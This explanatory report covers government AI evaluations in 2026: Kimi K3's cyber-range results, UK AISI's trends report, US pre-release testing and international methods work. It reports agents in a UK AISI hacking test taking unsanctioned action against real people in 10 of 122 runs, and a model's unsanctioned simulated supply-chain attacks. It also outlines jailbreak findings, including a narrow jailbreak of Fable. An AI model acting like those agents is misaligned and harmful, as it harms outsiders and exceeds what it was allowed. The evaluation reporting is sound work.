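The average step reached gives more information about the ten attempts than the number of completions. A completion count scores an attempt that stops at step 2 and one that stops at step 31 both as zero, whereas the average also reflects how far each unfinished attempt got. K3's average includes its one completion, so its other nine attempts must have reached about step 15 on average, or roughly halfway, which distinguishes it from a model that completes one attempt but usually fails at the start.

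Suppose each model's attempts have a standard deviation of eight steps, an invented but plausible figure. The standard error of an average over ten attempts is 8/√10, about 2.5 steps, and the standard error of the difference between two models is about 3.6. The leading American models' 11.5-step lead over K3 would be more than three standard errors. K3's six-step lead over GLM-5.2 would be only 1.7, so the range results alone might not establish that K3 is better.

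The average number of steps completed can mislead because, as TechInformed points out, later steps take longer and require more specialised knowledge. Going from step 17 to step 28 is therefore harder than going from step 1 to step 12. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a coarser scale that groups the 32 steps into nine milestones.

The steps also come largely in sequence, so a single obstacle can stop a model that could have completed all the later steps. UK AISI notes that it cannot tell from the step counts alone whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

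### Missing defenders and missing benchmarks

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it network access. They also listed several differences between the range and a real company. The range has no active defenders or security software, the model is not penalized for setting off alerts, and the designers built in a route to the data.

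Those differences could matter a great deal over 32 steps. If a security team had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step, an attack that would otherwise succeed would get through with probability 0.95^32, or about 19%. If K3 finishes one undefended attempt in ten, it would finish about one in 50 against this team.

However, a real attacker can try more than once. At a 10% success rate, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. The attacker may need only time and tokens to make those attempts against an undefended company, but a watchful company might notice the first failure and block the rest.

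The test may also have understated what K3 can do. UK AISI found in May that models would probably get further on its ranges with more than 100 million tokens, and a model that writes more at each step reaches that limit sooner. UK AISI also said it had probably underestimated earlier open-weight models slightly, because it had not looked for settings that suited each one.

The agencies warn that their results come from a small set of benchmarks. They calculated K3's aggregate capability score for hacking from ExploitBench alone, so its confidence interval is wider than those of other models, whose scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The interval reflects the uncertainty from having only 41 tasks, but not the possibility that K3 is much better or worse at hacking things other than browsers.

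Another limit is that the written findings do not name the leading American models. Those models averaged 76% on ExploitBench, but the best score in CAISI's 8 July report on GLM-5.2 was 57%, for Mythos Preview. Without names, readers cannot look up when the stronger models were released or calculate how many months K3 was behind them.

### Two scores for GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also differs between the two reports. CAISI first gave it 21.4%, while the joint assessment gives it 24.4%. The agencies do not explain the difference, and the joint assessment does not list the settings for GLM-5.2's run.

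CAISI's standard error for the first score was 0.9 points. If the second score has the same standard error, the 3.0-point difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time.

However, the published error of 0.9 is a poor guide to how much the score would change if CAISI repeated the test. It matches what the usual formula gives for 1,968 independent yes-or-no results (41 vulnerabilities times 16 milestones times three attempts). The errors for the other models in CAISI's report fit the same number of results. But milestones on one vulnerability are not independent, because a model usually has to reach the early ones before the later ones.

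The discrepancy has little effect on the comparison with American models, which were more than 40 points ahead of K3. It matters more between the two Chinese models, where K3 leads GLM-5.2 by about 8 points with the joint assessment's figure and by about 11 with the earlier one. A comparison of these two models is more reliable when both scores come from the same report.

### How officials and journalists summarised the findings

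Sacks had treated K3's release as a warning, but he welcomed the test as reassurance. According to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), he backed Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had cited the findings. Sacks said the panic over Kimi should stop because American models were still ahead, and that Trump's light approach to regulation was working.

The test supports the claim about American models, at least for hacking, but has no bearing on the claim about regulation. In the remarks InternetUA quotes, Sacks mentioned neither the completed attack nor the finding on safeguards. These findings matter most to a company that might be attacked, since it gains little from American models being better if a criminal can download K3.

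UK AISI's one-line summary in its list of publications has the same omissions, and says only that K3 trails the leading American closed models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, also led with the gap and presented it as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI. TechInformed opened with the completed attack, but explained that this result did not show how reliably K3 could attack real companies.

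The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covered the gap, the completion of the range and the safeguards. However, it described a 400-point increase in the aggregate score as a tenfold increase in the probability of solving a task, when it is a tenfold increase in the odds. It also reported that only a small group of models could complete the range, whereas the agencies say on their updated page that completions are "no longer exclusive to a small set of models".

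The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, could explain why K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would see few examples of hacking. This is possible, but the agencies did not investigate K3's training, and their results would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into K3's hacking ability.

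Moonshot released the weights of its next model, K3.1 Pro, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) found that the model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges with stronger defences, which weakened the case for reassurance.

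## The UK AI Security Institute's report on frontier AI trends

A week after Kimi K3 came out, UK AISI and CAISI published its scores under a title that named the model. UK AISI had done the same for an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, but in its first two years it shared most results only with AI companies and within government. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that this changed in December 2025 because models were improving so quickly in UK AISI's tests that it thought the public needed to see some of the evidence.

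The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from more than 30 models tested since November 2023. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced models at a given time. The institute intended to publish regular editions, but its list of publications up to late October 2026 does not include a second. The figures therefore cover 2023 to 2025, and later publications update only some of them.

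| Subject | Measure | Earlier result | Latest result in the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | Success on apprentice-level tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Cyber | Length of task a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Biology | Score on open questions, relative to experts | 40% lower (2022) | 60% higher (2025) |
| Autonomy | Success on software tasks of an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
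| Self-replication | Success on 11 simplified tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Safeguards | Expert time needed to defeat them | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

### Cyber tasks

UK AISI sorts its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that usually requires more than ten years' experience. The levels are somewhat loosely defined. The report's glossary defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years in the profession, but its list of milestones gives the figure as under one year.

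The length of a task, meaning the time a human expert would need, is also an estimate. UK AISI calculated that the length of the tasks models could manage was doubling roughly every eight months. It called this an upper bound on the doubling time, so the true pace may have been faster. The figure fits the results in the table. Early 2023 to mid-2025 is about 28 months, or three and a half doublings, which would raise the length from six minutes to 68.

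In May 2026, UK AISI found that the task lengths models could handle were doubling faster than before. The minister for AI told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that the new doubling time was five months, measured from late 2024, and that the most recent models were well ahead of that trend. If a model can complete one-hour tasks today, an eight-month doubling time implies that models will complete tasks of about 2.8 hours (2^(12/8)) a year from now, while a five-month doubling time implies about 5.3 hours (2^(12/5)).

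Narayan described these as tasks that models could "reliably complete", but the threshold in the December report was a 50% chance of success. If the May figure uses the same threshold, it measures capability rather than reliability, because a model could fail these tasks about half the time.

Part of the acceleration may come from the way UK AISI runs its tests. In July 2026 it showed that raising the limit on a model's computing power changes both the model's score and how fast frontier models seem to improve. The December report contains a similar warning about scaffolds. Two weeks of improvements to one model's scaffold raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate.

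Long attacks were still difficult for models in 2025. UK AISI reported results for the first three stages of a nine-stage simulated network, and success rates were low on the second and third. By the end of April 2026, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of UK AISI's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. The simulations differ, so these two results cannot be used to measure the rate of progress.

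### Chemistry and biology

UK AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one for chemistry and one for biology. People with PhDs or equivalent professional experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models first outscored the biologists in 2024 and had exceeded them by up to 60% by 2025. The models' performance in chemistry was catching up quickly.

The 60% is a relative difference. The biologists scored 38%, so a score 60% higher is about 61%, whereas a score 60 percentage points higher would be 98%. The 2022 models scored 40% lower than the biologists, or about 23%. The report's figure for troubleshooting experiments is also relative. Biologists scored 44% on those questions and the best models did almost 90% better, so the models scored a little over 80%.

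A high score on questions does not establish that a model helps anyone in a laboratory. UK AISI therefore asked non-experts to write an experimental procedure, some with the help of leading models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high with AI, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. What this means in practice depends on how often the internet group succeeded, which UK AISI left out:

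| Success with the internet only (hypothetical) | Implied success with AI |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 34% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 82% |

In its October 2026 work on safeguards in biology, UK AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models removed dangerous abilities while preserving useful ones. However, someone might be able to restore the dangerous abilities by training the model further.

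### Autonomy and self-replication

UK AISI also tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. The average success rate on these tasks was 60%, but the tasks are simplified and the model attempts them separately, so the result does not show that a model could complete the whole process. The best models did well on the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but poorly on the later ones.

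Suppose a model has to complete four stages and succeeds 90% of the time on two of them and 30% of the time on the other two. Its average success rate is 60%, but if the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four is 0.9² × 0.3², or about 7%.

In 2025, UK AISI had no evidence that models spontaneously tried to replicate, or that they deliberately underperformed in tests without being told to. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Its *Incident Report*, published a week later, disclosed that agents in one hacking test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. UK AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what they could do.

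The 8% figure is an average over 122 runs of several models, not the rate for any one model. In September, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Safeguards

UK AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many different harmful requests. By the time of the report, they had found one for every system they tested. The time needed increased from ten minutes to over seven hours between two leading systems, but this comparison used requests about biological misuse, which companies defend more heavily than most subjects.

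The 40-fold improvement is less general than it appears because it depends partly on what attackers already know. The experts could use a public attack against the first system but had to invent one for the second. The second system would become much easier to break if someone published the new attack before the developer fixed the weakness. UK AISI also found that some recent systems still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks.

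More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. In data from a public hacking competition, differences in capability accounted for under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort a company puts into them.

In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do more of the search for jailbreaks, the hours experts need to find one will become a poorer measure of how safe a system is.

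### Effects on users

UK AISI measured most of the societal results only once, so they have no trend. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The sampling error on the 33% is about two percentage points either way. People misremembering what they used a chatbot for is probably a larger source of error.

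Another survey, of nearly 2,500 voters, found that 32% of chatbot users had researched election topics with AI in the week before the 2024 general election. UK AISI calculates that these users made up 13% of eligible voters, which implies that about 41% of eligible voters used chatbots for any purpose.

UK AISI then compared AI with internet search in randomised trials. Both increased people's belief in accurate information and reduced their belief in misinformation by almost the same amount. The comparison is useful because people who don't ask a chatbot often search the web instead. UK AISI acknowledges that other studies have found larger effects on belief in misinformation.

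The report classified more than 1,000 public finance tools for AI agents by how much they let the agents do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. The analysis relied on what publishers advertised and did not check whether the tools worked or whether anyone used them.

### What the aggregate figures leave out

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented the report as bringing "hard numbers" to a debate full of speculation. Outsiders can check few of those numbers because UK AISI did not name the models or developers and withheld the details of its high-risk tasks.

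UK AISI had a good reason to withhold the tasks. A detailed description of a test for dangerous biological knowledge could help someone acquire that knowledge, and developers could train on published questions. The case for withholding the models' names is weaker. UK AISI says it wanted to illustrate trends, not compare companies. Confidentiality may also have mattered, since the institute tested some models before release and others with different safeguards from the public version. It also relies on developers' goodwill for access, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

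Because the December report does not name the models, a hospital choosing a chatbot cannot tell whether it is buying the system that took ten minutes to break or the one that took seven hours. Researchers cannot compare UK AISI's score for a model with the developer's own, and journalists cannot ask a company about its result. UK AISI has since named Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and other models in reports on their cyber capabilities, so no fixed rule prevented it from naming models in December.

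Sample sizes are also missing in places, although readers can sometimes work out a minimum. For the study of non-experts writing procedures, let a and b be the successes and failures in one group, and c and d those in the other. In a simple comparison of two groups, the variance of the logarithm of the odds ratio is

1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d.

If the interval of 2.8 to 7.9 is a 95% interval, the variance is about 0.07. Two equal groups would need at least about 130 results each to get it that low. The study was therefore reasonably large, but readers should not have to work out its size from a confidence interval.

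Elsewhere, the number of tasks is the main limit on precision. UK AISI normally ran each task ten times per model and calculated the standard error from the success rates on the individual tasks. The standard error can be at most about three percentage points for a score of 61% on 280 biology questions, but it could be as high as 15 points for a score of 60% on the 11 self-replication tasks, no matter how many times UK AISI repeated them.

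The line in the report's charts also shows the best score so far, so it can only stay level or rise. If ten models each have a true success rate of 50%, measured with a standard error of three points, the highest of their ten scores will average about 54.6%, and the line will rise even though the models have not improved. This effect cannot explain an increase from 9% to 50%, but it is a reason to ignore small steps.

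Other omissions make the models look worse than they were. UK AISI often could not fine-tune the models (train them further for a task) and did not give them as much computing power as they could use. For some models released before 2025, it tested a later version but plotted the score at the original release date, which can make progress appear slower.

UK AISI has released its testing software and a paper on the self-replication benchmark, and the report's software engineering tests used a public benchmark. Other laboratories can therefore repeat parts of the work on current models, but they cannot reproduce the report's anonymous data points.

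### Research on persuasion

UK AISI describes its work on persuasion in more detail in research papers. The trends report summarises the results of one, which appeared in *Science* two weeks earlier. Participants stated their views on a political issue before and after talking to a model, and the researchers compared the change with that in a control group. To isolate the effect of model size, they gave open models of different sizes the same additional training.

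Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade helped more than making it larger did. With such training, small models could rival much larger ones. Some methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, including prompting them to fill a conversation with supposedly verifiable facts.

These experiments compared models with one another and with a control group, so they could not show how a model compares with a skilled human. A model's success with people who have agreed to take part in an experiment may also not carry over to people who can leave the conversation at any time.

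### Effects on developers and ministers

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. That is evidence of useful work, but the count does not show how many the developers fixed or would have found themselves. UK AISI's effect on the safeguards in the trends report is also unclear. The safeguards improved after companies added new layers of training and monitoring. UK AISI had worked with some of those companies, but the report does not separate its contribution from theirs.

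In a statement on 7 September, Narayan cited the report's five-month doubling time and listed UK AISI's own incident alongside those at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a second statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) announced that UK AISI was helping to plan how the government should respond when agents cause serious harm. Narayan also promised to consider changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations would report near misses and share lessons from AI incidents.

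UK AISI's results were one of several influences, since the companies' incidents were also in the news all summer. The same statement extended a programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in government software. The Government Cyber Unit ran the programme's pilots, which had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments.

### Voluntary access and the cyber security bill

UK AISI can only test unreleased models that companies choose to share. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, as *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

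Later that month, it became public that the White House had asked American companies to wait for a US review before UK AISI tested their models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation as "Because they're American companies". After Washington reversed the request, Narayan told Parliament that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Within about a month, UK AISI's access had depended first on one company's decision and then on the US government's.

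The government tabled its amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the purpose is to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. On Smith's much broader reading, the developer of a model used by a power company or data centre could come under the bill as a critical supplier. The government could then require tests and impose sanctions on a developer that refused.

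That route suits released models better than unreleased ones, because a power company cannot depend on a model that has not been released. A developer might already be covered because of an older model, but it could argue that the power does not extend to its next one. The bill also concerns the security of essential services, so it is an awkward basis for testing persuasion or emotional dependence.

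Smith objects that Britain relies on foreign models and that more regulation could delay them. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Those figures suggest the problem is real but modest. Her complaint about scrutiny is stronger, because the government used the last main stage for amendments to introduce a power over companies anywhere in the world.

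On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It also wants the government to address the lack of any power to halt a dangerous release. Access for testing would not provide that power. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, and the committee is seeking evidence on a global convention on AI safety that Britain could promote during its G20 presidency in 2027.

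ControlAI, a campaign group that wants UK AISI to become an independent regulator, says the government has already promised to put it on a statutory footing. UK AISI has not asked to become a regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help companies develop standards and explicitly does not seek to mandate requirements. Under the government's plan for the cyber bill, ministers would still have to consult industry and pass secondary legislation before the new AI measures could take effect.

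## Testing before release in the United States

CAISI, like UK AISI, tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Two years later, the US government was influencing when companies could release their best models. The government has published very little about how much test results affected those decisions.

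### Agreements with five developers

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. The agreements cover tests before and after release. Developers often supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary and does not mention any power to delay a release.

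By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many took place before release, or what counts as one evaluation. It lists fewer than ten published CAISI reports on particular models, most of them Chinese open-weight models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the private tests find serious problems.

In December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published a joint report on OpenAI's o1, about two weeks after the model's release. They tested o1 on hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and compared it with earlier models. In the American tests, o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges, and the best of the other models solved 14. That difference is too small to establish much about hacking in general. The institutes did not say whether OpenAI should have released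 the model.

### An executive order with a classified threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

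Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer could ask whether a model under development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The 30 days come before those partners receive the model, so the public might wait much longer. The administration had previously considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq.

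CAISI has a limited role in this process. The order requires consultation with the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but CAISI's mandate is to lead NIST's unclassified evaluations. A developer has to ask whether its model is above a classified threshold, because it cannot work this out from CAISI's published scores.

Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on these tests authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

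### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those on its staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the directive.

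Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A demonstration of it had uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped test Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

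On this account, the tests and the directive concerned different weaknesses. A model can resist every attempted universal jailbreak and still be vulnerable to a narrow one, and Anthropic had warned at launch that this was likely. Officials may have had other evidence they did not share with the company. But the known trigger was a report from Amazon, and no published government evaluation supports the withdrawal.

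Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a program that detects and blocks particular requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, while CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once at a 99% block rate, but less than a 10% chance at 99.9%. Anthropic added that the few answers that got through might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. However, the classifier would also block harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

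CAISI tested the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before the government restored access to the models. According to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*, Anthropic said CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, their findings do not explain why the government removed access under the old safeguards and restored it under the new ones.

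According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the Commerce Department gave other reasons for lifting the controls in a letter dated 30 June. Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department had also reassessed the risk of diversion, in which a controlled product reaches someone who should not have it. CAISI's results may have influenced that reassessment, but they are not among the reported reasons. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and Anthropic began restoring customers' access to Fable on 1 July.

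### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company instead started with a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but objected to making it the default, saying it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

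Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed officials what the model could do. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the officials supported a wider release unless further testing raised concerns. A bad test result could therefore have delayed the wider release. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, according to Forlini (2026). NIST's list of publications includes no report on the model.

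Only OpenAI's own results are public. OpenAI wrote that the most capable version, Sol, had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself. It also reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. These results make the government's caution understandable, but they do not show what government testers found or whether two weeks of restricted access made anyone safer.

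### A framework the public cannot read

The White House finished the framework at the start of August and went through it with selected companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites people briefed on the meetings, the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It would therefore not apply to the open-weight Chinese models that CAISI has assessed publicly. During the review, covered models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them.

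Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release. Tests of these versions better reflect the model people will use, since companies can change a model's behaviour and safeguards late in development. But testing so close to release leaves less time to fix the problems testers find.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the documents in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release products. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also called for the documents to be published.

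The government refused on 30 October. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported:

| Records withheld | Pages | Main grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law and confidential advice |
| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Confidential advice |
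| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law and commercial confidentiality |

According to the government's descriptions of these records, the 28 messages identify partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model, which suggests that officials approved names rather than merely receiving them. OpenAI had written only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, while Axios reported that the government had approved about 20 companies. The earliest message dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release and five weeks before the framework was ready. The descriptions do not name the companies or models, so this message may concern a developer other than OpenAI.

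There are good reasons for some secrecy. An exact threshold for dangerous hacking ability could help a developer train a model to score just below it, and a customer list may be commercially sensitive. The case for keeping all seven pages of the framework secret, including any rules on deadlines or appeals, is weaker. Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework, its legal basis, its trusted partners and the terms of a related programme for sharing information about software flaws, so even a complete victory in court might not reveal any test results.

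### Voluntary testing or a licence

The administration calls the framework voluntary, and the order supports that description. No company has to submit a model under the framework, and the order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) nevertheless described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. He had made the same argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. There he conceded that no single step creates a licence, but argued that OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a request after the government had removed Anthropic's models. He also noted that news of official approval preceded GPT-5.6's wide release.

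Both descriptions can be accurate because the pressure came from outside the order. The disclaimer applies only to the section on testing, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used export controls, which let it require a company to get a licence before giving foreigners access to a product. A developer may therefore be free to ignore the framework and still lose the ability to sell its model.

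The evidence for a general licensing system is weaker than the evidence that the government can stop a release. The evidence for licensing consists mainly of one compulsory withdrawal, one request that a company accepted, and the 28 messages. Google had also given the government a cybersecurity model before release, but early access alone is not a licence. Clearer evidence would come from how officials treat a developer that declines to take part and releases a covered model anyway.

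Neither company objects to government involvement as such. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases if it is based on a statute, a fair and transparent process, and technical facts. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review. EU law provides such powers, including compulsory access for the EU's AI Office.

### Evaluation in federal purchasing

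The government can also use test results when deciding which AI systems to buy. CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. According to NIST, the memorandum is meant to support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try out and use AI models from several companies.

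An evaluation before release can affect a government's decision even if the evaluator has no power over the developer. Suppose an agency wants a model to sort 100,000 letters, and each mistake costs $5 in staff time to correct. A model priced at 10 cents a letter with a 5% error rate would cost $35,000, including corrections. One priced at 4 cents with a 10% error rate would cost $54,000. Without an evaluation of the error rates, an agency comparing only prices would choose the second model and spend $19,000 more.

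CAISI's tests for national security risks would not provide those error rates. A model's skill at attacking browsers is weak evidence of how consistently it sorts letters, so evaluators would need to test it on tasks, documents and instructions like the agency's own. They would also need to repeat the tests when the developer updates the model.

Federal purchases also depend on factors other than test results. According to the Center for American Progress, the Defense Department has tried since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Center links the dispute to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate the terms of a contract for classified systems, not to a poor evaluation.

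## Common practices for measuring and reporting

A purchasing officer can compare scores from two evaluators only if both used similar methods. Since November 2024, public evaluators have been trying to agree on methods through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

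The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it in December 2025 at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

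Members still describe the network's purpose differently, though this need not prevent them from agreeing on methods such as how to calculate a margin of error. Britain emphasises trust and confident adoption. The American agency NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it takes part to promote practices that support innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

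### Three laboratories test one model

In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these results, in per cent:

| Laboratory | GSM8K (school mathematics) | SQuAD 2.0 (reading) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 at first) | 77.5 |
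| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The laboratories compared their code and logs to find out why their mathematics scores differed. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the text's length. After the corrections, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than half of the errors it first recorded came from the test and not the model.

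Some questions in the reading test have no answer in the passage, and a model loses marks for inventing one. The American laboratory told the model to reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions, while the other two laboratories used basic instructions. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British score, a gap more than 20 times the British margin of error. The laboratories also gave the model different numbers of worked examples, so the pilot cannot show which difference affected the scores most.

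The institutes did not say what their margins represent, which affects how to interpret the 1.6-point gap between Britain and the United States in mathematics. If the margins are standard errors, the gap is about two standard errors wide and could just about be due to chance. If they are 95% intervals, the gap is about four standard errors and almost certainly real.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

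Singapore and Japan led the next multilingual exercise, published in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Another language model judged whether each response was acceptable, and speakers of each language checked its judgments.

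Human evaluators judged one model's responses acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Every language averaged within about 10 to 15% of English, but some individual results differed widely. In Japan's own tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Both models protected privacy better in some other languages than in English.

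The automated judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. For one model, Japan published a full comparison on 400 prompts. People found 81 responses unacceptable, and the judge flagged 41 of these and no others. The acceptance rate would therefore have been about 90% using the judge alone, compared with about 80% using people's ratings.

The Japanese team considered the judge promising for screening. Its lack of false alarms saves work, but misses matter more in a safety test, because a reviewer who reread only the flagged responses would never see the other 40. Across the languages, a common mistake was accepting responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

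In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, Britain tested Mistral Large on the hacking benchmark Cybench and on a French benchmark, with translations from Japan and South Korea, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). This time the members agreed on the prompts before testing, which saved much of the work of reconciling results afterwards.

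### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

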